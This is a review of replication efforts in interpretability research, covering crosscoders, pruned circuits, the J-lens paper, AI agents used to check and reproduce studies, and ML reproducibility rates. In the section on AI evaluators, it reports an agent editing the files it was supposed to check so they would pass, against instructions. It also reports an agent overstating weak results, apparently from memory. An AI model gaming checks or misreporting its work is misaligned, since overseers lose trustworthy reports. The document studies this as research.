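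Other advice concerns choices that a careful reader would probably get wrong. To get a sparse graph, the team recommends leaving five to ten times more features active than the final graph should have and pruning the rest, instead of training very sparse transcoders. Fine-tuning the transcoders to match GPT-2's predictions brought the predictions closer, lowering a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But the *replacement score*, the share of influence that the graph can trace back to the input instead of to error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

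Anthropic's papers included an appendix on spreading the training over many processors, but that advice came from a lab with plenty of them. EleutherAI had to work out a different way to divide the job for people with only a few processors.

### Crosscoders and the difference between two models

Companies turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. Researchers can look for what changed with a *crosscoder*, an SAE that reads the activations of both models at once and gives each feature one strength but a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction for the base model has a length close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

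Anthropic introduced sparse crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) and asked readers to treat the note like a talk at a lab meeting. The features fell into three groups: those shared by the base and chat models, those found only in the base model, and those found only in the chat model.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B. They found the same three groups of features as Anthropic. Most shared features had nearly the same direction in both versions, as in Anthropic's models, with a few striking exceptions.

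The replication team's statement of contributions mentions no help from Anthropic, but the team had experience and existing work to draw on. It included Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Nanda supplied training code for a related kind of crosscoder, and Connor Kissane, who ran the experiments, chose the settings based on his experience with SAEs. The team used Anthropic's basic recipe from April 2024. The replication is good evidence that a short preliminary note can be enough for experts, but it is little evidence about whether others could do the same.

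One of Kissane and colleagues' results did not match Anthropic's. They found about 225 chat-only features and about 60 base-only ones, whereas Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers. They could not explain the difference and noted that they did not know what data Anthropic had used.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed up on this discrepancy in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They tried to reproduce the equal numbers with artificial data, but the crosscoder found more exclusive features in whichever model had more. Together with the Gemma result, this persuaded them that the symmetry came from Anthropic's models or training setup and is not a property of crosscoders. This would have been hard to discover with Anthropic's models alone, because the symmetry appeared consistently in them.

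The three groups themselves turned out to be less solid than the replication had suggested. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the usual penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only. The penalty is

λ × strength × (length in base model + length in chat model)

Suppose λ is 2 and a feature has a strength of 1. The concept contributes a vector of length 5 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. Representing the base part adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error. The crosscoder therefore sets the base length to zero, even though the concept is present in the base model.

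The other problem is that two features can incur the same training penalty as one. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and a length of 1 in each model adds a penalty of λ × 2. A base-only and a chat-only feature that always respond together add λ × 1 each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features with identical directions.

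To measure the extent of the problem, they checked how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in their crosscoder with the usual penalty failed this check. They saw similar effects in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, which they could examine because its weights were public.

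Keeping a fixed number of features active, as TopK does, largely removes both problems, because it doesn't penalize length and a split feature uses up two places instead of one. Minder and colleagues used a variant that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs. They tested it by adding chat features to the base model's activations and letting the chat model finish the computation. The half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over nine early tokens of the response, and the other half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, the features that looked least specific did slightly better than those that looked most specific.

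Minder and colleagues confirm the idea behind crosscoders but not the original way of interpreting them. Their improved crosscoder contains chat-only features for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal. Kissane and colleagues had repeated Anthropic's experiment correctly, but using the same penalty also reproduced its flaw. Nanda also supervised the study by Minder and colleagues, so the correction came partly from the replication team.

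### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models

Leo Gao, whose team had developed the TopK SAE at OpenAI, later led work on training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, rather than explaining ordinary transformers after training. The researchers then pruned each model down to the parts it needs for one narrow task. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from ordinary models and looked easy to understand.

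In 2026, an Anthropic fellow repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories. The training code closely followed OpenAI's public code, but the fellow had to write the pruning code from scratch. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits for matching pronouns to names and for a simplified IOI task, but the advantage was weaker for choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

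The fellow then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 components. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning can evidently assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use.

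Some components also functioned differently after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the components left after pruning hardly respond to anything except names.

The clearest failure involved the IOI task. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using Mia's gender to choose the opposite pronoun. The fellow pruned the same model 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with good scores. Many of these got nearly every prompt wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

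The fellow points out that these results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The results may also exaggerate the problem in OpenAI's circuits, because OpenAI replaced pruned activations with averages, while the fellow replaced them with zeros. The fellow chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful.

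### The global-workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outsiders began to replicate almost immediately. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method for reading at each layer which words a model is ready to output.

An older method, the *logit lens*, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into scores for words. The method fails if the two layers represent things differently. Suppose a middle layer represents France as (1, 0) and the last layer represents it as (0, 1). The J-lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). Researchers find this matrix by measuring how small changes in the middle layer affect the last layer, at the same and later positions, and averaging the results over many texts.

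Anthropic claims that the representations this lens picks out, which it calls the J-space, carry the intermediate steps of Claude's reasoning. Once "France" is represented in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but lost the ability to do more demanding tasks. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious in the brain.

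Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft, and he replicated parts of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda writes that the core claims replicated, but his individual results are mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
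|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive |
| Telling the model to think about something | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Recall of facts in several steps | Ambiguous |
| Planning in poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The multi-step recall test uses questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" If the model first works out "France", swapping France for another country should change the answer. It did in the open-model replication, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The directions for France and Paris may be similar. If so, swapping one would partly swap the other, and the changed answer would not be evidence of an intermediate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked better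 than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which Nanda had cited as evidence against the similar-directions explanation.

Nanda had also named the arithmetic results among the most convincing in the paper. The replication therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the lens reads meaningful concepts than to the claim that the model reasons with them. Nanda suspects that the tests failed because Qwen was too weak or because his team made a mistake.

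According to Nanda's commentary, a coding agent given the paper built the lens "pretty well", and two of the appendices were very helpful, one for building it and one for checking it. His team computed the matrix from 25 short texts instead of the paper's 1,000, because Anthropic had reported that far fewer would be enough. The test questions took more work because they had to suit Qwen's abilities.

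*JLence* (2026), an unreviewed hobby project, reimplemented the method from a blog post and tested it on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a single Apple computer. It reproduced five of six findings. On Gemma-2 9B, exchanging France for China changed the model's answers for capital, language, continent and currency all at once, but it also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany.

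The sixth finding was that the J-space matters for deliberate reasoning but not for routine language. Anthropic had made Claude misidentify a Spanish text as French, but Claude kept writing in Spanish. The models in *JLence* also misidentified the language, but they switched to French. Blocking the J-space in Gemma-2 9B reduced multi-step reasoning by 36%, but blocking random directions reduced it by 32%. *JLence* attributes these results to the models' size and a simpler way of identifying the J-space. The sixth finding is central to the comparison with a workspace, but Nanda does not report repeating the experiments behind it.

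Anthropic also released code, and *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced on 10 July that Neuronpedia offered the J-lens for 12 open models. But a self-described beginner who tried the J-lens on GPT-2 Small found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 may be a poor test because the logit lens works unusually well on it. One setting, ignoring the first 32 tokens of each text, improved the right word's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300th to about 400th.

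Experienced teams already knew to be careful with the start of a text, where activations can be abnormally large. Nanda's team skipped the first four tokens, and Kissane and colleagues had skipped the first. For GPT-2, the attribution-graph team had added an extra token before each prompt and excluded it from the analysis. Nanda mentions the precaution in his commentary on the J-lens, but the other two teams described theirs in documents about different methods, where a beginner would be unlikely to look.

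## AI agents asked to repeat and check the papers

Nanda's team had a coding agent build the J-lens from Anthropic's paper. It is easier to control what an agent knows than what a person knows, because someone who has spoken to the original team can't forget the conversation. Researchers can give one agent only the paper, give another the paper and the code, and let a third also run the code. If only the third notices a problem, reading the paper and the code was not enough to reveal it.

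The drawback is that the agent's language model may have been trained on the paper and on what people later wrote about it.

### Reading the report, reading the code, running the code

Bai and colleagues, in *The Story is Not the Science*, made this comparison for interpretability research in February 2026. One of them, Chenhao Tan, had argued in a talk (Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*) that agents could already run such experiments and that the bottleneck was now checking their work. The team built an evaluator called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it 30 projects:

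- ten attempts by another agent to replicate known results, including the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, induction heads and modular addition;
- ten investigations by that agent of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm;
- ten code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

The evaluator works through a checklist of up to 23 items. For coherence, it checks, for example, whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code follows the plan. For reproducibility, it checks whether the code runs, whether its logic is right, and whether repeating the experiment gives numbers within 5% of the original. For generalisability, it checks whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. To repeat an experiment, a fresh copy of the agent reruns the existing code rather than reimplementing the method from the text. It receives the plan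 and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted evaluators. One saw only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Human experts went through the same checklist, and the table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
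| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Report and code | – | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Report and code, with code run | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Reading the report is nearly enough to judge whether its argument is coherent. The very low figures in the other columns are harder to interpret, because random answers to yes-or-no questions would agree with the experts about 50% of the time. The restricted evaluators did worse than that because they usually answered "fail" when they could not check something. They failed between 75% and 90% of projects on each generalisability item, while the human experts recorded only three such failures in all 30 projects. An evaluator that passed everything it could not check would have agreed with the experts far more often with the same information.

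Individual checks are more informative than overall agreement. This table shows the share of projects that each evaluator failed:

| Problem | Report only | Report and code | Code run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code departs from the plan | 0% | – | 23.3% |
| Code has errors of logic | 0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Some code crashes | 66.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Software environment can't be restored | 43.3% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
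| Repeated numbers differ by more than 5% | – | – | 36.7% |

The evaluator that saw only the report never flagged a logical error or a departure from the plan. Evaluators flagged logical errors at about the same rate whether they only read the code or also ran it, though not necessarily in the same projects. Comparing the numbers required running the code, which also showed that most projects' software could be set up.

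One of the differing numbers is a score that rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on repetition because the research agent's code had used only the first 20 examples. The agent's report did not mention this, so the replicating agent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The number of ABC sentences behind the IOI circuit's 87% was similarly unreported. The shortcut would have been visible in a log of the original run, but such logs are often missing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of research-agent systems come with released code but only 38% with random seeds and records of the runs.

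The numbers differed by more than 5% in 11 of the 30 projects, but the repeated experiment led to a different conclusion in only one.

### The human-written repositories

93% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check, but the problems were less serious than these figures suggest. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a single "fail" in any evaluation counted. Many of the crashes were mistakes that the research agent fixed a few steps later, and one of the most common failures was duplicated code, which doesn't make a result wrong.

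The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, slightly more than the agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). The clearest difference was in statistics. Six of the ten human projects adequately reported the uncertainty of their main results, but none of the agents' 20 did. However, all the failures to generalise were in human-written repositories, partly because their demonstration code was often written for one type of model.

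Two repositories had problems that nobody could have found by reading the papers. One belongs to a 2024 study by Gandikota and colleagues on removing a concept from a language model. To show that the concept was gone, they trained probes to detect it and attacked the model to try to bring it back. When Bai and colleagues checked the repository in January 2026, it contained neither the probe-training code nor the attack code, so a replicator would have had to write both. The other, from a 2025 study of how models track what characters in a story believe, contained a notebook that would not open because its closing brackets were missing. A programmer could probably fix that in minutes.

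The human experts noticed both problems, but they spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository, compared with one hour on an agent's replication. MechEvalAgent took about an hour per human-written repository. Few peer reviewers will spend half a working day running someone else's code, so an automatic check that catches missing files would be useful even if it made many mistakes.

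In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files. They also credit it with finding 51 problems that the experts had missed, although their breakdown by category implies 68. Around a quarter of those 68 are probably disputes about duplicated code, which the experts were much less inclined to count as a fault.

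The experts' verdicts are a weak standard too. All three experts were co-authors of the study, and each project had only one judge, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. Agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, so we can learn little about published research from the overall failure rates.

### Explaining known circuits again

In one replication, an agent had to find the IOI circuit. The circuit it found achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. But the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model behind the agent remembered the published conclusion.

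Haklay and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in a published circuit and 20 example prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could look at where a head attends, apply the logit lens to its output, and patch its activations. It ran about 14 such experiments per component, and Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

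Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M, greater-than, the coloured-objects circuit of Merullo and colleagues, one that completes acronyms, and one that tracks which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The team calls the agent's performance competitive, though it rarely matched the experts on every component. Claude did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results and required to answer in one go, so choosing its own experiments gave the agent no clear advantage.

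Some of the disagreements raised doubts about the published labels. Tigges and colleagues had listed head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently see it attend to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, which is too often to be an accident but too rarely for the label to be a good description. However, the original label described the head's role in IOI sentences, so a test on ordinary text can't refute it.

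The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. The 40 heads in its largest group supposedly fetch the right object by attending to it. In a test with 500 prompts, 28 of them gave the right object the most attention on fewer than half the prompts, and one did so on only 2%. Several members of Haklay's team had written the original paper, so they were criticizing their own labels.

They also devised a test that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change can therefore serve as a distance between the heads. A *silhouette score* then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head it is

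(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to the head's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the averages for the five circuits tested.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
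| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones for every circuit. This is new support for the groups, because the original teams had not used this method. The support is modest, since even the best score is far below 1 and the coloured-objects groups score barely above zero.

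### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or internet access. It named all 16 heads in five of the published groups and added only two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Claude's knowledge of the published answers was easy to overlook. During the experiments, it never said that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its explanations were imperfect. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said that it had no specific information but still described an algorithm broadly like the published one. Such a task has so few plausible solutions that a well-informed guess can look like a replication.

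To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, the team scrambled the results before the agent saw them:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α ranged from 0, where the agent saw the real results, to 1, where it saw only noise. The agent's accuracy on IOI barely changed at lower noise levels but dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7. An agent that was only reciting the paper would have done equally well at every noise level, so this one must have used the evidence.

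The flat part of the curve is ambiguous. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.6, "Mary" still gets 0.36, while shuffling gives 0.54 to a random word. If the random word is different for each prompt, the right name still stands out as the one that makes sense every time. The agent may have identified the right name despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. This test also can't rule out that the agent used the evidence to confirm what it remembered.

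Memorisation undermines the use of agents to test whether a paper's written description is sufficient for replication. If a model was trained on the paper's code, tutorials and later corrections, it may succeed even though the description is inadequate. The model's general skill is less of a problem than its knowledge of the particular answer, since a human replicator would also bring general skill.

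One way to check for memorisation is to compare an agent's accuracy on papers from before and after the end of its model's training data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) did this with two agents that were given the original studies' replication materials. Claude Code's accuracy was 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, and OpenAI's Codex scored about the same on both. Memory evidently made little difference there. This is only weak evidence that the same would hold for interpretability, because an agent that can run the original code has little need to remember a number, and regression results are much harder to memorise than the fact that a certain attention head copies names.

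### Circuits the model can't have read about

A clean test of whether an agent can replicate a result without recalling it needs either a result newer than the agent's training data or a network for which the published answer is wrong. Shuffling the heads within each layer of GPT-2 Small is an easy way to make such a network. It makes the published list of indirect object identification (IOI) heads wrong without changing the network's outputs, so it would expose an agent that recited the list. An agent could still remember that there should be name-mover heads and search for them, so an unfamiliar task is a stricter test.

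Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent on 84 small transformers whose circuits come from known programs, including the one that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. They left out IOI because of the memorisation problem. The agent received the circuit and a few inputs and outputs, and had to explain each component and work out the task. The best model for each measure identified the right type of role for 79% of the components and the right task for 83% of the transformers. Models did worse at describing the components in detail, where the best scored 0.59 out of 1.

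An agent that can't recall the answer from memory may still guess it. In 31 of these cases, the team let Claude Code work without the prescribed steps of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network at all and inferred the task from the examples. Yet it identified the task as often as the agent that followed the steps, so a score for the final answer doesn't show whether an agent did the experiment.

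Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. The paper describing the circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. Human raters found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 explained 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only 1. Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, but here it often mistook components whose activations only correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

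Agents have been tested in similar ways on SAE features. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* describes an agent finding a ribosomal-RNA feature in a genomics model. Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in a preprint, so this is a rediscovery only if the agent's model had not been exposed to the preprint. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test, in which ten agents had to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, in dictionaries of 131,072 features. The features are public, but the agents had no internet access and seem unlikely to have remembered the right feature numbers.

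The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts and not to similar ones (92.9 against 98.9). They were much worse at finding features that, when strengthened, make the model write about the concept (31.5 for the best agent against 57.8 for the experts). A replicator who checked only which texts activate a feature would miss most of the difference between agents and experts.

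### Agents with only the paper

None of these interpretability studies tested an agent on a new paper with and without its code. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) comes closer. It gave two agents five levels of information about one 2014 study, from the research question alone to the complete code and data. With the methods section, the agents reliably reached the original conclusions. They matched all the published numbers exactly only when they had the original code, and then both did so every time. The models could have read about a study this old, but they evidently did not recall the exact numbers.

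Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave an agent only the paper materials. In 12 runs on four papers, the agent reported a match for all 158 claims it had set out to test. That result is less impressive because the runs differed in how they divided a paper into claims, how close their numbers came to the paper's, and what evidence they accepted as sufficient.

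The results in *RECLAIM* (2026), which covers machine learning more widely, are much lower. Its strongest agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, so the decline may partly reflect harder experiments, not only missing files. Even with all the necessary files, every agent failed on most of the papers, so an agent's failure is poor evidence that a paper left something out.

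## Success rates in machine learning and the replications nobody published

The replications described so far mostly concern well-known results, and all of them are publicly documented to some extent. They can't show how often attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. The best available success rates come from machine learning in general.

### 255 papers without their code

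In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reports trying to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He worked from the written descriptions without looking at the original code. A paper counted as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

Raff also recorded features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful replication. He succeeded much more often with papers that he found easy to read and with those that stated their hyperparameters (settings such as λ that the user has to choose). He succeeded less often with papers that had many equations per page. Releasing code made no significant difference, but since Raff never read the code, this only suggests that authors who release it don't write noticeably clearer papers. The readability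 result is a little circular, because a paper probably seems clearer to someone who has replicated it.

For 50 papers, he emailed the authors, presumably when he was stuck. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not.

Some of this gap may be due to which authors answered and not to what they said, since people who know that their method works are probably more willing to discuss it. But if the answers explain all of it, and Raff would have reproduced only one of the 26 without them, his total would fall from 162 to 141, or 55%. On that assumption, the papers alone were enough slightly more than half the time, and a few emails added eight percentage points.

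Raff's 63.5% success rate is not a reliable estimate for machine learning, although Gundersen and colleagues cite it as one. Raff chose the papers and made all the attempts himself, so the rate depends on his interests and skills. Gundersen's team used the original materials where they existed and reproduced 11 of 22 highly cited AI studies at least partly. They succeeded with 86% of the studies that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data, so code evidently helps replicators who are willing to read it.

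Neither rate applies to interpretability. Raff's sample ends in 2017, before anyone had published a circuit in a transformer language model. Interpretability papers may be easier to reproduce, since many study small public networks, but they also offer interpretations, which Raff's method hardly tests. He could confirm that an algorithm works by getting similar numbers, but similar numbers would not have exposed the mistaken interpretation in the first Othello-GPT paper.

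Raff also worked before coding agents existed. An agent can try several readings of an ambiguous paragraph overnight, so a paper with the same gaps may be easier to reproduce now, though it is still incomplete if the agent has to guess what is missing. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that replication typically reveals underspecified details, and that filling them in takes the same sort of exploration as new research.

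### How often interpretability papers come with code

Nobody seems to have counted what share of interpretability papers release their code or trained weights. The closest figures concern language processing as a whole. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, found that code was becoming more available at five major conferences, especially those that promoted reproducibility. They also tried to reproduce eight papers from one of them, EMNLP 2021, and concluded that the code releases "leave much to be desired".

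Counting links to code would therefore overstate what replicators receive. AI agents and human experts also found that some interpretability repositories lacked the code for a main experiment. Conference rules don't guarantee even a link. Trott provides the code and data for his study of previous-token heads, but the checklist that NeurIPS attaches to such papers doesn't require researchers to release code.

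### Two student teams and one paper

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) gives a certificate to reproducibility studies. Two certified studies from 2025, both by teams of mostly University of Amsterdam students, examined the same interpretability paper, so their conclusions can be compared.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 Small nearly always copies. The team traced the outcome to a few attention heads, including two in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the false word when they attend to it. Multiplying these two heads' attention to that word by 5 raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 50%.

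In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) had the original code, but it was spread over several branches of the repository. They had to change many scripts substantially to get them working, and they fixed coding errors that had caused mismatched results.

Ortu and colleagues say repeatedly that they kept only prompts about facts the model gets right when nothing misleads it. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this held for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. Anyone replicating the work from the paper would have built a different dataset from the one behind the published numbers.

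The mistake mattered little. On properly filtered prompts, the same change to the two heads raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 46%. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of the paper's main findings in both GPT-2 Small and the larger Pythia 6.9B. The exception was the claim that the models store the fact at the subject's position, here "iPhone". Neither the original results nor the new ones for Pythia supported it.

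In GPT-2, the claim seems to depend on the choice of prompts. More than half were about either vehicles or computers and electronics. In nearly all of these, the answer was the company that makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". For topics like entertainment, where the subject doesn't reveal the answer, the signal at the subject's position was weak and the change to the heads was less effective. Correct answers outnumbered copied ones only in the two large categories and "Internet and Telecom".

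Two more tests narrowed the finding. Rewriting the second half of the prompt as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") brought the share of correct answers to about 50% without any change to the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the team found no comparably powerful heads, and their best intervention raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

The second team, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran the original experiments on the original datasets. Most results matched. The best multiplier for GPT-2 was 10 rather than the published 5, but 5 did nearly as well. The team also repeated the original paper's mistaken description of the prompts as ones the model could answer correctly, apparently without checking it.

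They did correct the explanation. Ortu and colleagues had called the heads "factual recall heads", which suggests that the heads promote true answers. But when the prompt contained a true statement, strengthening the heads could suppress the true answer as well. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, which promotes the true answer only when the copied word is false. The IOI circuit supports this reading, because the same two heads are its negative name movers, which suppress the right answer.

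Campregher and colleagues also compared the paper with a study of another Pythia model by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. That study had not specified whether it scaled a head's attention to every token or only to the false one, so the replicators had to infer from the different results that it was probably every token.

Two studies of one paper can't provide a success rate for interpretability. Both teams judged the paper "reproduced", but each missed something important that the other found, which shows how little that verdict conveys.

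### Why replications go unpublished

A replication on this scale takes effort. Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours of computing for their final results and another 40.5 for tests and failed runs. Students at least learn the methods by doing this work. An established researcher who spends weeks rebuilding someone else's experiment will most likely learn that it works, which is hard to publish and does little for a career. Miller's team produced a software library from its reimplementation, but most replicators don't.

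Many replications end up in social media posts. One AI safety researcher repeated a much-discussed fine-tuning experiment with one kind of example removed from the training data, found that the effect persisted, and reported this only in a Twitter comment. Someone who later wants to know whether the result depends on those examples is unlikely to find that comment.

Failures are even less likely to be written up, because saying a paper is wrong takes more care than confirming it. One student examined a well-received AI safety paper and called it mostly false, saying its good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup. The student did not name the paper, because a fair public explanation would have taken about ten more hours. The student also had not contacted its authors, so a missing detail might have explained the negative result. Such a report is nearly useless to anyone else,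 and nobody can tell how many similar ones stay private.

Paying people to do replications might lead to more of them. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes a new project that plans to hire people for this work, starting with a summer pilot. The organisers considered offering bounties to volunteers instead but think the incentives are too weak, partly because the computing alone can cost thousands of dollars.

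The shortage of replications may be smaller than it looks, because researchers who build on a result usually have to get it working first. Merullo and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium as a step toward studying a different task. Software developers do something similar when they test their tools. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a library for finding and evaluating circuits, includes a validation study on a behaviour that earlier work had characterised.

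This is a good argument for trusting results that many people use, but a weaker one for trusting the rest. The published record probably looks too favourable, since a researcher who can't get the starting result to work will often choose another project. Follow-up work also tends to reuse the original code, so it can inherit the original bugs.

### New places to publish

Replicators have recently gained more places to publish. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language-processing systems, announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability in its 2026 *Call for Papers*. A replication with a striking new finding could already be published there, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's Othello study was in 2023. The organisers of the accompanying BlackboxNLP challenge say that narrower work on the practical difficulties of interpretability often lacks a suitable venue.

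The challenge's organizers invited participants to strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, or try it on other models, and they explicitly welcomed negative results. They say the challenge aims to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. That may make authors more cooperative, but a replicator sometimes has to conclude that a paper is wrong. Submissions closed at the end of July 2026, so it is too early to judge what the challenge has achieved.

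The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, long the main venue for reproducibility studies, became an official track of NeurIPS in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures, provided that TMLR has already accepted the study. The study must concern work published at a top machine-learning conference or journal since 2025, which excludes the original IOI, Othello-GPT and SAE papers. This rule also seems to exclude research published only on a company's own website, which is how Anthropic has released much of its interpretability work.

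A third event's *Call For Papers* asks authors to document the difficulties they met and what worked well. These accounts would be especially useful for methods like SAE training, where the next team can't tell which setting to change if they know only whether a replication succeeded.

### Code and data that stop working

Replication also gets harder over time as the original materials become unavailable. Missing data prevented an exact retraining of BERT. In 2023, copies of the Pile, the text collection used to train Anthropic's one-layer transformer, were removed because of copyright complaints about books in it. Other people then circulated versions without those books, but a network trained on one of these versions is not trained on quite the same data.

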